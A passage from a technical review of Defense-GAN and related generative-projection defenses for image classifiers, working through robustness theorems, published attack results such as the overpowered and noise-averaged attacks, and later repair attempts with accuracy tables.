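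The mean distortion is more informative. By the rough estimate in the previous section, an attacker who moves only along the range would need about 2.8 times the usual distortion if the classifier's gradient pointed in a random direction. The measured factor was only 1.46, so the changes to which this classifier is sensitive must lie closer to the range than random changes would. This is plausible because the generator has learned to draw the same differences between digits that the classifier has learned to respond to.

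Even the factor of 1.46 probably overstates the protection. A test image usually lies a little outside the range, so the attack covers some distance just by starting at the projection. Suppose that this gap is 1.0 and that the range is nearly flat nearby. The squared distances then add up, and of the total length of 2.1 only √(2.1² − 1.0²) ≈ 1.85 comes from movement along the range. An attacker could avoid paying for the gap by submitting

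x + G(z′) − G(z*)

where G(z*) is the projection of x and G(z′) is the mislabelled image. This shifts the original parallel to the range, and an exact projection onto a flat range would return G(z′). Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, build adversarial images in the same way, although they attack ordinary classifiers and want mainly to preserve fine detail that the decoder would lose.

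### How much protection an exact projection gives

An exact projection does guarantee something if on-range adversarial images are far away. Take an image x in the range, and let r be the distance from x to the nearest image in the range with a different label. Suppose the attacker submits an image x′ at a distance of less than r/2 from x. Since x is itself in the range, the earlier bound on the distance between the clean image and the projected one reduces to twice the length of the perturbation:

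‖P(x′) − x‖ ≤ 2‖x′ − x‖ < r

A perturbation shorter than half the distance from x to the nearest adversarial image in the generator's range cannot change the label, whatever its direction, because the projected image stays too close to x.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, prove the same result with the same argument. From any classifier f, they construct a new classifier that finds the image in the generator's range closest to its input and applies f to that image. This is Defense-GAN with an exact projection. The new classifier agrees with f on every image in the range, so it is just as accurate there. The smallest perturbation of such an image that changes the new classifier's label, in any direction, is at least half the size of the smallest one that changes f's label while staying in the range.

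The factor of one half cannot be improved in general. Suppose the range is again the unit circle, x is at (1, 0), and the only differently labelled point on the circle is (−1, 0), at a distance of 2. A perturbation of 1.01 moves x to (−0.01, 0), whose closest point on the circle is (−1, 0). For nearby points on the circle, the required perturbation is much closer to the full distance. An on-range adversarial image 30 degrees away is at a distance of 0.518, and the attacker needs a perturbation of 0.5 to reach a point that projects onto it. If the range were flat, the required perturbation would equal the distance.

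The measured distance of 2.1 is only an upper bound on r, because the attack found mislabelled images at that distance but others may lie closer. Half of it is therefore not a certified distance. Even if the attack had found the nearest on-range adversarial image every time, half the mean distance would be about 1.1, less than the 1.45 that was enough to fool the undefended classifier.

For a real image, the guarantee also has to allow for the gap between the image and the range. Let η now stand for a distance instead of a step size, and suppose that the real image x lies within η of its projection G(z). The attacker submits x′ at a distance of at most ε from x, and the defense projects it to G(z′). Applying the triangle inequality twice gives

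‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ ‖G(z) − x‖ + ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − G(z′)‖

The first two terms are at most η and ε. The last depends on whether the defense rejects distant inputs. Invert-and-Classify, as Jalal and colleagues define it, rejects an image if its reconstruction is η or more away. For any image it accepts, the last term is below η, so the two projections are within 2η + ε of each other. Without rejection, x′ may lie further from the range, but no further than η + ε, because G(z) is within that distance. The bound then becomes 2η + 2ε.

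With η = 1 and ε = 1.5, for example, the projections can be up to 3.5 apart with rejection and up to 5 without it. If the classifier gives the same label to every image in the generator's range within the relevant distance of G(z), the attacker cannot change the defense's output for x.

Jalal and colleagues point out that the bound of 2η + ε holds even if gradient descent finds a poor match. The rejection test checks the image the search returned, so a bad search can cause a rejection but not a gap larger than the bound. Without rejection, the bound relies on the search finding a match for x′ at least as good as G(z).

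Both bounds describe the worst case, and they weaken quickly as the generator gets worse. With a gap of η = 3, the bound is 6 even for a perturbation of length zero, although an exact projection always gives the same output for the same input. The bound is this loose because the inequality treats the two errors as if they pointed in opposite directions.

### Searching for pairs of nearby images

Jalal and colleagues turned the bound into an attack. Instead of starting with a photograph, they look for any two codes whose images are close together but get very different outputs from the classifier. In other words, they maximize

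L(C(G(z)), C(G(z′))) subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖₂ ≤ 2η + ε

where L measures how much the two outputs differ. They call this the overpowered attack, because the attacker chooses both images and in effect also decides what the defense's search returns.

If V is the largest difference that any such pair can produce, then no attack within ε of a real image can change the output of Invert-and-Classify by more than V, as long as the defense accepts both images. Showing that V is small would therefore prove robustness. However, gradient methods find only particular pairs, which give a lower bound on V, so failing to find a bad pair does not prove that V is small.

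The researchers tried the search on a classifier that labelled CelebA faces by gender and had no special training for robustness. They set the squared distance limit to about 2.46, an average squared difference of 0.0002 per colour value of each pixel. Pairs that were too far apart incurred a penalty scaled by a multiplier, and the search alternated for 10,000 steps between adjusting this multiplier and moving the codes. Because the penalty enforces the limit only approximately, they counted a pair as valid if its average squared difference was below 0.0005. If colour values run from 0 to 1, that threshold corresponds to a typical change of less than 6 levels out of 256.

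93% of the pairs were valid. The classifier gave different labels to the two faces in 57% of the valid pairs, or about 53% of all pairs. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, averaged 2.47 between the two outputs. If the researchers used natural logarithms, that is about the difference between being 94% confident that a face is male and 94% confident that it is female.

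The divergence is better evidence of a weakness than the 57%. The generator's range is connected, so it always contains pairs of almost identical images that the classifier labels differently, and finding them does not show that the classifier is unusually fragile. But a well-behaved classifier would have low confidence on both faces and give them nearly the same output, while this one gave them opposite labels with high confidence.

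These pairs are also less damaging than they look, because neither face has to resemble a real photograph. Jalal and colleagues observed that the faces tended to combine features of both classes, with small but meaningful differences such as facial hair. Such a face may have no correct label, so a classifier that labels the two faces differently has not necessarily made a mistake. None of the pairs fooled the full defense, because its search does not return exactly the image it receives. Jalal and colleagues also state that the attack lowers the accuracy of Invert-and-Classify to 0%, but this is hard to reconcile with the 43% of valid pairs that still got matching labels.

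The distance limit was very strict for a face generator. A squared limit of 2.46 means that 2η + ε is about 1.57, so η can be at most 0.78 even if the attacker changes nothing. For a 64 × 64 colour image, which has 12,288 values, that is a typical error of less than two levels out of 256 per value. Real faces probably lie further from the range, and a limit that covered them would have widened the search for bad pairs.

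### A limit for data from a smooth generator

Fawzi and colleagues prove that if the generator is smooth, no classifier can make on-range adversarial images arbitrarily far from the original images. Their theorem applies to images x = g(z), where g is the generator and z is a code of d numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. The classifier f can be any function that assigns one of K labels. The distance from x to the closest image in the range with a different label is r_in(x).

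The smoothness assumption limits how much the image can change when the code changes. There must be an increasing, invertible function ω such that, for all codes z and z′,

‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖₂)

The simplest case is ω(s) = Ls, where L is a Lipschitz constant, the most that the image can change per unit of change in the code. Let pᵢ be the share of generated images with label i, let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, and let aᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ). Then for every distance t in the domain of ω⁻¹,

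P(r_in(x) ≤ t) ≥ Σᵢ [Φ(aᵢ + ω⁻¹(t)) − Φ(aᵢ)]

If no label covers more than half of the images, the right-hand side is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ω⁻¹(t)² / 2)

The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a lower bound on how much a set grows when a margin is added around it. If a set of codes has probability Φ(a), then all codes within a distance s of the set have a total probability of at least Φ(a + s). Half-spaces reach this minimum exactly. For each label i, the proof applies the inequality to the set of codes with any other label, which has probability 1 − pᵢ = Φ(aᵢ). Adding a margin of s brings in codes with label i whose total probability is at least Φ(aᵢ + s) − Φ(aᵢ). Each of these codes is within s of a code with a different label, so the corresponding images are within ω(s) of each other. Setting s = ω⁻¹(t) and summing the bounds over all labels gives the theorem.

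Take ten equally common labels and a Lipschitz generator. Each aᵢ is then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, and the theorem gives the following minimum shares:

| Distance t | Share of images with a differently labelled image in the range within t |
|---|---|
| 0.16 L | at least 25% |
| 0.37 L | at least 50% |
| 1 L | at least 88% |
| 2 L | at least 99% |

A code of 100 standard normal numbers has a typical length of about 10, so for half of all images, changing the code by less than 4% of its length can change the label, even with the best possible classifier. This result about codes doesn't require any smoothness assumption.

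Whether the corresponding change to the image is small depends on L. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that they have the same average length as the codes. With L = 1, half of the images would have a differently labelled neighbour within 4% of an image's length, a severe limit on the classifier. With L = 20, that distance would be 74%, and the theorem would hardly restrict the classifier.

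The generator from the earlier example of separate clusters, G(z) = z + 3 · tanh(50z), has a Lipschitz constant of 151. If a classifier splits the generator's outputs at zero, the Lipschitz form of the theorem places half of them within 102 of a different label, although nearly all of them lie between −6 and 6. The tanh term adds at most 6 to the distance between two outputs, so ω(s) = s + 6 is also valid, and the more general form of the theorem then lowers the 102 to 6.7. The true median distance is 3.7.

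Another restriction of the theorem that matters for Defense-GAN is that it counts any change of label, whether or not the new label is wrong. Even a perfect classifier has to switch from 4 to 9 somewhere, and an image near that switch counts as vulnerable although every label is correct. Fawzi and colleagues extend this reasoning to human vision and conclude that if people are robust to small perturbations, a smooth generator with many latent dimensions can't be an accurate model of natural images.

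The theorem also measures a perturbation by its norm, not by whether a person would notice it. Finally, it applies to generated images, whereas an attacker starts with real ones. For real images, another theorem in the same paper bounds the average distance to a change of label, allowing perturbations in any direction. If ω is concave, this bound exceeds the one for generated images only by the Wasserstein distance between the generated and real distributions. For ten equally common labels and a Lipschitz generator, the average is at most 0.47L plus that distance.

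A classifier reaches the limit exactly if its boundaries are flat in the latent space and the smoothness inequality is an equality. A classifier whose regions are scattered falls far short of it. In one example, where two labels are arranged like a checkerboard over codes of 100 numbers, at least 63% of codes lie within 0.01 of a different label, compared with 0.8% for a single flat boundary.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, object that the theorem requires images of different classes to have nearby codes, which need not be true of real data. They use a separate generator for each class and count actual mistakes. Let eᵢ be the classifier's error rate on generated images of class i, and let Lᵢ limit how fast that class's generator changes near a typical code. The share of images with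 an on-range adversarial image within ε is then at least

Σᵢ pᵢ · Φ(Φ⁻¹(eᵢ) + ε/Lᵢ) − δ

where pᵢ is the share of class i and δ is the chance that a random code violates the smoothness limit.

If ε equals Lᵢ and δ is negligible, a classifier with a 5% error rate in every class can't have a robust accuracy above about 74%. An error rate of 0.7%, like that of the digit classifier Athalye's team attacked, raises this limit to about 93%. A classifier without errors has no such limit. A classifier's existing errors therefore make on-range adversarial images unavoidable, and the generator's smoothness determines how far away they can be.

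Researchers still disagree about whether real images meet such assumptions. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist only if the data concentrate on small parts of the space of possible images, and that a stronger form of concentration guarantees that one exists. The paper also constructs a provably robust classifier for data near flat, low-dimensional subspaces. Real images need not lie near such subspaces, and a generator's range is curved. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) still treats how well the theorems fit natural images as an open question.

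### Distances measured inside and outside the range

Fawzi and colleagues also measured how much a generated image must change before a classifier labels it differently. They trained generators with 100-number codes on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. For several classifiers, they searched for the smallest such change, both within the generator's range and without that restriction. The table gives the size of these changes as a percentage of the average length of an image. For a quarter of the images, the change was at or below the figure shown.

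| Dataset and classifier | Within the range | Any direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, LeNet | 3.3% | 0.39% | 8.5 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 3.1% | 1.1% | 2.8 |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.48% | 0.023% | 21 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.59% | 0.020% | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 0.83% | 0.20% | 4.2 |

These ratios support the idea behind Defense-GAN. Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, an attacker restricted to the generator's range needed 20 to 30 times as much distortion as an unrestricted one. If the searches found the true minimum distances, an exact projection would raise the VGG network's distance about tenfold, from 0.023% to at least 0.24%. For ResNet-101, however, the guaranteed distance would be 1.55%, compared with 1.4% without the projection, so the projection might add almost nothing.

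On-range adversarial images were still very close to the original generated images. If a typical pixel is mid-grey, a change of 0.48% is less than one grey level. No person would see the difference, but it changed the VGG network's label for a quarter of the generated images. An exact projection onto the range would not remove any of these changes. The premise that the range contains no nearby adversarial images was false, at least for this network and generator.

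The theoretical limits were much higher, at 36% of an image's length for SVHN and 10% for CIFAR-10. The classifiers were therefore far more fragile within the range than they had to be given the smoothness of the generators. Better training could in principle have moved the on-range adversarial images much further away. Zhang and colleagues also found a large gap between their theoretical limits and the accuracy of the best robust classifiers on images from generators trained on MNIST and ImageNet.

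Other experiments also found that on-range adversarial images exist but are harder to reach. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found them significantly harder to obtain than ordinary adversarial images, and they usually required a larger change to the pixels. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) used artificial images from a fully known generating process, so a badly trained generator could not distort the result. An attack on the latent codes had only limited success, whereas an attack on the pixels exposed mistakes that were less excusable. More recently, Khine and colleagues argue that, within a small distance of a given photograph, a range with few dimensions often does not intersect the misclassified region at all.

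The MNIST result is less favourable to the defense. The attack by Athalye and colleagues needed only 1.46 times as much distortion within the range as outside it, even though it started from real digits and the distortion had to include their distance from the range. This factor isn't directly comparable with the ratios in the table, which come from generated images, other datasets and a different measure of the typical distance. But an exact projection would have protected the classifier only slightly on MNIST, the dataset on which Samangouei and colleagues reported their best results.

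### Generated images that copy no photograph

An attacker who doesn't need to imitate a particular photograph has many more images to choose from. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image, including a new one, that people recognize correctly and the classifier mislabels. A forged stop sign, for instance, could have an unusual size or typeface as long as drivers still read it as a stop sign.

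They used an AC-GAN, a type of GAN whose generator receives the desired class as well as a random code. To make the classifier label an image of class y as class y′, the attacker searches for a code z that minimizes

−log f(y′ | G(z, y)) + λ₁ · D(z, z₀) − λ₂ · log c(y | G(z, y))

Here f is the target classifier's confidence in a label, and c is the confidence of a separate classifier trained with the generator. The first term pushes the target toward the wrong label. The middle term penalizes code values that move too far from a random starting code z₀, so that different starts produce different images. The last term keeps the image recognizable as class y to the separate classifier.

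The attack works for much the same reason as ordinary perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed those to many small pixel changes adding up, and Song and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the code. If the classifier's score is roughly linear in a code of 100 numbers, 100 small changes can add up to a different label while the image stays within the generator's range.

Because the true label of a new image can't be inferred from a nearby photograph, five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled each image. The attack counted as successful only if a majority chose the intended class. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority label was correct 99.6% of the time.

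The researchers first attacked two MNIST classifiers with certified defenses, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness up to a stated distortion. For one classifier, the proof showed that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could succeed on more than 5.8% of images. The unrestricted attack succeeded with 88.8% of its generated images. For the other classifier, the proven limit was 35%, and the attack reached 86.6%. These results don't contradict the proofs, which cover only small changes to existing images.

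The generated images also fooled a classifier with multi-step adversarial training. Of these images, 85.2% succeeded, while the best published attack using small perturbations had fooled the classifier on 10.4% of MNIST digits. The two rates measure different kinds of robustness, because the attacker generating images could choose new ones freely and had no distortion limit.

Song and colleagues tested other classifiers on the images that had fooled the adversarially trained network but that people had recognized correctly. A network with the same design but ordinary training labelled 95.1% of them correctly. Most of the digits were therefore clear enough to classify, so the mistakes were specific to the attacked network and not the result of bad drawing.

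However, people could often tell that the images were artificial. In a test with digits generated to attack one of the certified classifiers, workers who saw a generated digit next to a real one picked out the generated digit 76.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the attack instead used ordinary perturbations large enough to fool the classifier about as often, workers identified the altered digit 92.9% of the time.

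Human checking is still the laborious part of such attacks. *AT-GAN* (2019) points out that agreement from the separate classifier doesn't guarantee a realistic image. Later attacks have needed less access to the target. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) uses a black-box attack to search the codes of StyleGAN2, a generator of detailed photographs.

Song and colleagues did not attack Defense-GAN, and their generator was different from its WGAN. But a white-box attacker has the defense's own generator and could search its codes in a similar way, with people checking which digit each image shows. An exact projection would return every image found this way unchanged. The images would be legible digits that the defended classifier gets wrong, though most might be too far from any digit in the test set to lower robust accuracy as researchers usually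 measure it.

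## Breaking the approximate projection from inside the range

For every test digit, the attack on an exact projection found an image in the generator's range that the classifier mislabelled. When Athalye and colleagues tried the attack on Defense-GAN itself, it failed because Defense-GAN's gradient descent search does not return exactly the image it is given. The search stops at a different code from the one the attacker chose, and the classifier may label that code's image correctly. Athalye and colleagues write that the search moves the image off the generator's range, but this can't be literally true, since every image the search returns is G(z) for some code z.

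### How search error restores the correct label

An attack that minimizes distortion tends to stop just after the label changes, so a small error in the search can change the label back. For the generator whose range is the unit circle, suppose the clean image is at 0 degrees and the classifier mislabels points beyond 30 degrees. If the attacker submits the point at 31 degrees, an exact projection would return it unchanged, and the attack would succeed.

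A real search with a step size of 0.05 that starts at 0 degrees and stops after 20 steps reaches only 27.1 degrees, where the label is still correct. If the search starts at 62 degrees, it stops at 34.9 degrees, where the label is wrong. Whether the image at 31 degrees fools the classifier therefore depends on the random start. The image at 40 degrees is more reliable for an attacker, because a search from 0 degrees stops at 34.9 degrees and one from 80 degrees stops at 45.1 degrees, and the classifier is wrong at both points. This image needs 28% more distortion than the one at 31 degrees.

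Search error thus acts like random noise added before classification, although Samangouei and colleagues did not design it to. On a circle, a few restarts would remove most of the error because one would probably begin near the right angle, but in a latent space with 100 dimensions, a random start near the right code is very unlikely. The error is also largest in the weak directions, which a short search barely reproduces. If the attacker's change lies in those directions, the reconstruction loses most of it and retains whatever the random start contained there.

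### An attack that allows for the error

Jalal and colleagues planned for this noise in the 2019 version of *The Robust Manifold Defense*, and so took up the challenge that Carlini (2018) had set in his conference talk. Their attack looks for an image in the range that the classifier still mislabels after a random disturbance. Let C_j(u) be the classifier's score for label j on image u, and let y be the true label. The Carlini-Wagner loss is then

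M(u) = max_{j ≠ y} C_j(u) − C_y(u)

which is positive when the classifier mislabels u. (The paper prints "arg max" instead of "max", which would give a label and not a score.) The attacker looks for the code z that maximizes

E_τ [ M( G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖₂ ) ] subject to ‖G(z) − x‖₂ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

Here τ is a vector of 784 numbers drawn from a normal distribution, one per pixel. Dividing τ by its Euclidean norm gives a unit vector in a random direction, and σ sets the length of the noise.

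The attacker starts the search at the code of x's projection. At each step, the attacker makes 100 noisy copies of G(z) and adjusts z to raise the loss over all of them. The attacker uses the copies only to compute the gradient and submits G(z) without noise, so only G(z) has to stay within the distortion limit.

A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces that limit. The attacker maximizes the following expression over z while minimizing it over λ ≥ 0:

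E_τ [ M( G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖₂ ) ] + λ · (0.0051 − ‖G(z) − x‖₂ / 784)

If G(z) is too far from x, the bracket is negative and the minimization raises λ, which penalizes the excess distance more heavily. Once G(z) is within the limit, λ falls and the classifier's mistake gets more weight. Because the bracket is always tiny, Jalal and colleagues used a step size of 10,000 for λ. At an l2 length of 4.5, for example, the bracket is −0.00064 and λ rises by 6.4 per step. λ starts at 1,000 in their pseudo-code but at −1,000 in their appendix, probably because the code defines λ with the opposite sign.

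In outline, the attack is:

```
z_start = code of x's own projection
repeat for each restart:
    z = z_start
    lambda = 1000
    repeat:
        draw 100 random noise vectors of length sigma
        gain = sum of M(G(z) + noise) over the 100 vectors
        room = 0.0051 - ||G(z) - x|| / 784
        move z to increase gain + lambda * room
        lambda = max(0, lambda - 10000 * room)
keep the restart with the largest average M
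submit G(z)
```

All restarts begin at the same code and differ only in the noise they draw. The rule for choosing among them ignores distance, so it could select an image that exceeds the distance limit, but Jalal and colleagues state that their final images are within the limit. They describe the method as their pair search combined with EOT, the averaging method for random defenses. However, their method starts from a real digit and moves a single code, so it is closer to the attack on an exact projection with noise added.

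This attack takes much less computation per step than BPDA, which repeated the defense's whole search every time the image changed. The attacker searches once for a starting code and runs the defense only to test the finished image. Each step in between passes one code through the generator and 100 noisy images through the classifier. The attacker doesn't need to know the defense's random starting points.

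### What the noise contributes

Suppose the attacker is choosing between two images in the range. For the first, M is 2, but a little noise lowers it to −3 half of the time, so its average is −0.5. For the second, M is 1 and the noise moves it up or down by at most 0.5, so its average stays near 1. An attacker who averages M over the noise would pick the second image. One who ignored the noise would pick the first, which the defense's search would often turn back into a correctly labelled digit.

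EOT would normally average over runs of the defense, repeating the search many times at each step. Adding random pixel noise takes far less computation, but the noise only roughly resembles search error, because the error is the difference between two images in the generator's range, while the noise can point in any of 784 directions. Chen and colleagues report that the generator Athalye's team used had a code of 128 numbers. If so, only about 16% of the noise's squared length would lie along the range on average, and noise of length 0.5 would correspond to a search error of about 0.2.

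Averaging over noise can't fully explain why the attack works. If M were linear around G(z), the noise would leave its average unchanged, so noise affects the attacker's choice only where M curves. The new objective also differs from the earlier one after the label has changed. The attack on an exact projection minimized distortion, so going further would have served little purpose, while Jalal and colleagues keep raising M until the image reaches the distortion limit.

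In the earlier attack, the mislabelled images lay at a mean l2 distance of 2.1 from the originals. A limit of 0.0051 per pixel allows a distance of 4.0, so most images can move well past where the label changes, like the point at 40 degrees in the circle example. Jalal and colleagues report no test with σ = 0, so their results do not show how much of the success came from the noise and how much from the extra distance.

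### Accuracy of 3% and 5%

Jalal and colleagues attacked all 10,000 MNIST test images with two versions of the defense's search.

| Search | Steps | Restarts | Noise length σ | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings used by Athalye and colleagues | 20,000 | 20 | 0.5 | 3% |
| Original settings | 200 | 10 | 1 to 3.5, searched for each image | 5% |

BPDA had left accuracy at 55% with the long search. In an independent test with the original settings, projection alone had lowered the classifier's accuracy by only about two points, so search failures on clean digits can't explain the drop to 5%.

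The shorter search needed more noise because it reproduces the attacker's image less faithfully. In the circle example, a search that starts at 0 degrees and stops after 10 steps instead of 20 returns 25.4 degrees for a point at 40 degrees, and the classifier labels the result correctly. To fool the classifier, the attacker would have to submit a point at about 50 degrees, for which the search returns 31.4 degrees. Jalal and colleagues also point to the variation between runs of the short search, which means the image has to withstand larger disturbances.

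They tried σ = 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5 for each digit. A noise vector of length 3.5 is almost as long as the whole permitted perturbation, but it changes a typical pixel by only 0.125, and its component along any one direction is typically also about 0.125.

A less accurate search can therefore protect the classifier better than an accurate one, at least against an attacker who expects an exact projection. Samangouei and colleagues had seen a similar effect under black-box FGSM, where very long searches restored some of the adversarial noise. But a defender can't keep shortening the search to gain protection, because the classifier then mislabels more clean digits. At the original settings, the search's inaccuracy added little protection once the attacker accounted for it.

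### How much change the limit allows

The two results allow large perturbations. An l2 length of 4.0 is equivalent to switching 16 pixels from black to white, while the average perturbation that fooled Athalye's undefended classifier was equivalent to switching about two. Jalal and colleagues used much smaller limits of 1.5 and 2.5, equivalent to about two and six pixels, when they tested adversarially trained classifiers in the same paper.

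In those tests, a classifier given standard adversarial training with a multi-step attack was 89.9% accurate at a perturbation limit of 1.5 and 76.1% accurate at 2.5. The tests used 40 steps of projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient and pulls the image back to the limit whenever a step goes past it. The classifier had trained only against perturbations up to 1.5. Its accuracy would probably be lower still at 4.0, where Defense-GAN scored 3%, but the paper does not report it, so we can't compare the two defenses at that limit.

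The limit is fair, however, for testing the original claims. Samangouei and colleagues reported at least 95.6% accuracy on MNIST against FGSM with ε = 0.3, which can produce perturbations with an l2 norm of up to 8.4, more than twice the new attack's limit. An image from the generator may still break the FGSM rule by changing a few pixels by more than 0.3, since its changes are likely to concentrate along the strokes of the digit. The Carlini-Wagner test avoids this complication because it measures l2 distortion and sets no limit on it. Samangouei and colleagues reported 91.6% to 98.9% accuracy on that test, and the new attack disproves the robustness those figures seemed to show.

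It is unclear whether 0.0051 was a maximum or an average in the BPDA test, but this doesn't give the new attack an advantage either. Jalal and colleagues applied it as a maximum to every image, so their rule was at least as strict as the BPDA test's.

An image that moves 4.0 within the generator's range might also turn into a different digit. Jalal and colleagues show some of the images that fooled the classifier below the originals, but they don't report a test in which people labelled them. Such a test would matter more here than for ordinary perturbations of the same length, because the generator has learned to draw the changes that turn one digit into another. If some of the altered digits had changed class, the classifier's new labels for them would be right and the 3% figure would be too low.

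The results imply that accuracy is no higher than 3% or 5% at any larger limit, since the attacker could submit the same images, but they don't show what it would be at smaller limits. Jalal and colleagues did not publish accuracies for Defense-GAN at 1.5 or 2.5, so the results can't be compared directly with their other tests.

### Counting success against a random defense

The search over σ raises a separate doubt about the 5% result. Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks and counting the best one for each image, since an attacker can use whichever works. This is sound for a deterministic defense, but if the defense's output is random, each additional attempt also gives the attacker another chance to succeed by luck.

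Suppose that each of the six values of σ produced an image with a 39% chance of fooling one run of the defense, and that the six outcomes were independent. At least one attempt would then succeed on

1 − 0.61⁶ ≈ 95%

of the digits, although every single image would fail more often than it succeeded. Even unaltered digits would benefit from repetition. In the independent test mentioned above, the classifier mislabelled 2.9% of clean digits after projection. If these errors were independent between runs, six runs would produce at least one mistake on 16% of digits.

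Both calculations assume more independence than is realistic. Some digits are consistently harder to reconstruct than others, and an image that fails with σ = 1 may fail because the classifier is confident in its label rather than by chance. The inflation is therefore probably smaller, but the paper doesn't include enough detail to determine its size. Jalal and colleagues write that they searched over σ for each image, but do not say whether the chosen image then had to fool a new run of the defense. They released their code and models, so other researchers can add that requirement.

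White-box attackers can legitimately choose σ for each image, because they can run the defense on their own computers before submitting anything. To measure how well this works, one would choose σ using one set of runs and count successes on another. Whether repeated attempts should count depends on the application. Someone trying to get a picture past an automatic filter may be able to submit it six times, while a bank might read a forged cheque only once.

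Other researchers have used stricter rules for deciding when an attack on a randomized defense succeeds. For two defenses, Athalye and colleagues also reported results that counted an image as adversarial only if the classifier got it wrong ten times out of ten. *Stochastic Substitute Training* required three consecutive successes against Defense-GAN. An image with a 39% chance of fooling the defense on each run would pass that test only 6% of the time.

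The 3% result is less open to this objection. Jalal and colleagues report a single noise length for it, σ = 0.5, and the long search with 20 restarts should vary less from run to run. If each image was run through the defense once, random variation would largely average out over 10,000 digits, leaving a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. The 3% is therefore better evidence about the attack, though it applies to a search 200 times as long as the one Samangouei and colleagues proposed.

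### Independent attacks and smaller perturbations

Two other research groups attacked Defense-GAN with their own methods, but neither repeated the noise-averaged attack. *Stochastic Substitute Training* used a gray-box attack, in which the attacker has only partial knowledge of the system. Each query to Defense-GAN took so long that crafting adversarial images was very slow. The attack was also less successful than against the other defenses in the study, which the paper tentatively attributes to the generator. Requiring three consecutive successes may have contributed, since any variation between runs then favors the defense.

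Chen and colleagues provide better evidence about smaller perturbations. They run the search to its solution z*, then take five steps of gradient ascent away from it. They then descend back toward z* and differentiate through only this short descent. This gives an approximate gradient of the search with respect to the pixels, so the attacker can leave the generator's range without relying on BPDA's identity function.

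They run this attack from two starting images, the original x and an adversarial image inside the generator's range, and keep whichever result has less distortion. Like Carlini and Wagner, but unlike Jalal and colleagues, they look for the smallest change that fools the defense, so their attack measures how much distortion is needed.

On MNIST, they trained the system to distinguish only 3s from 5s, with codes of 8, 16 or 32 numbers. The table gives the mean l2 length of the perturbations. The published lengths are for pixels ranging from −1 to 1, so they are halved here to match the scale from 0 to 1.

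| Numbers in the code | Attack by Chen and colleagues | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 16 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 32 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

BPDA needed more distortion as the code got shorter, while the new attack needed about the same amount each time. This supports the explanation that the projection removes much of what BPDA changes, since a shorter code leaves fewer directions within the range. Chen and colleagues suspect that BPDA worked as well as it did for Athalye's team only because that team's generator had a long code.

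The mean length of 2.8 is well below the limit of 4.0 used for the 3% result, so an attacker can often fool this kind of defense with less distortion than that limit allows. But 2.8 is an average, and some images needed more. The lengths may also overstate the distortion needed with ten digits, because a two-digit task gives the attacker only one wrong label to aim for, while the usual MNIST task offers nine, and the closest of nine is generally easier to reach. Chen and colleagues drew their accuracy curves from only 100 images.

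They found that many of the digits the search returned for their adversarial images were ambiguous and belonged to no class. An attack can evidently succeed by leading the search to a part of the range where the generator produces poor images, even if the result isn't a clear example of the wrong digit. Even so, they judged Defense-GAN's protection comparable to that of adversarial training in their tests. This is consistent with the 3% result, because a defense can increase the distortion an attacker needs and still fail on nearly every digit when the limit is 4.0.

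## Attempts to repair the idea

Attackers had found two weaknesses in Defense-GAN. The classifier mislabelled some images inside the generator's range, and search error no longer protected the classifier once attackers accounted for it. Some later researchers retrained the classifier or did without one, and others replaced the search or the generator.

### Training the classifier on images from the range

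Jalal and colleagues concluded that projection alone was no defense, and used their pair search to train a better classifier. They intended this Robust Manifold Defense to make Defense-GAN's unstated premise true, so that the generator's range contains few images that are close to real ones but that the classifier mislabels.

During training, the search looks for two codes z and z′ whose images are at most 2η + 2ε apart but get very different outputs. The classifier's weights then change to reduce

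μ · L(C(G(z)), C(G(z′))) + (1 − μ) · L(y, C(x))

where x is a training image with label y. The first term pulls the two outputs together, the second keeps the classifier accurate, and μ sets the balance between them. The pair needs no label, because the first term only asks for similar outputs on similar images.

Jalal and colleagues argue from the triangle inequality that robustness on such pairs also protects real images. The argument holds only if the system still projects its input onto the generator's range. Suppose the range is the horizontal axis of a plane and a classifier switches labels at a height of 0.1. The classifier gives every point in the range the same label, but raising a point by 0.11 changes its label. An exact projection would undo that change, but the classifier alone would mislabel the raised point.

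In the MNIST experiment, the classifier ran without projection, so it also needed ordinary adversarial training. Jalal and colleagues started with a classifier trained against l2 perturbations of up to 1.5. They found 50 pairs of images in the range of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generator trained together with an encoder, and took a single gradient step to bring the classifier's outputs on each pair closer together. They then ran five more passes of adversarial training, and repeated the whole cycle about ten times. They warn that with too many pairs, the classifier can overfit to the generator's artifacts and end up guessing at random.

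The table gives accuracy on MNIST test images under 40 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). TRADES is a form of adversarial training that weighs clean accuracy against robustness.

| l2 limit | Standard adversarial training | TRADES | With on-range pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.9% | 91.9% | 96.3% |
| 2.5 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 95.2% |

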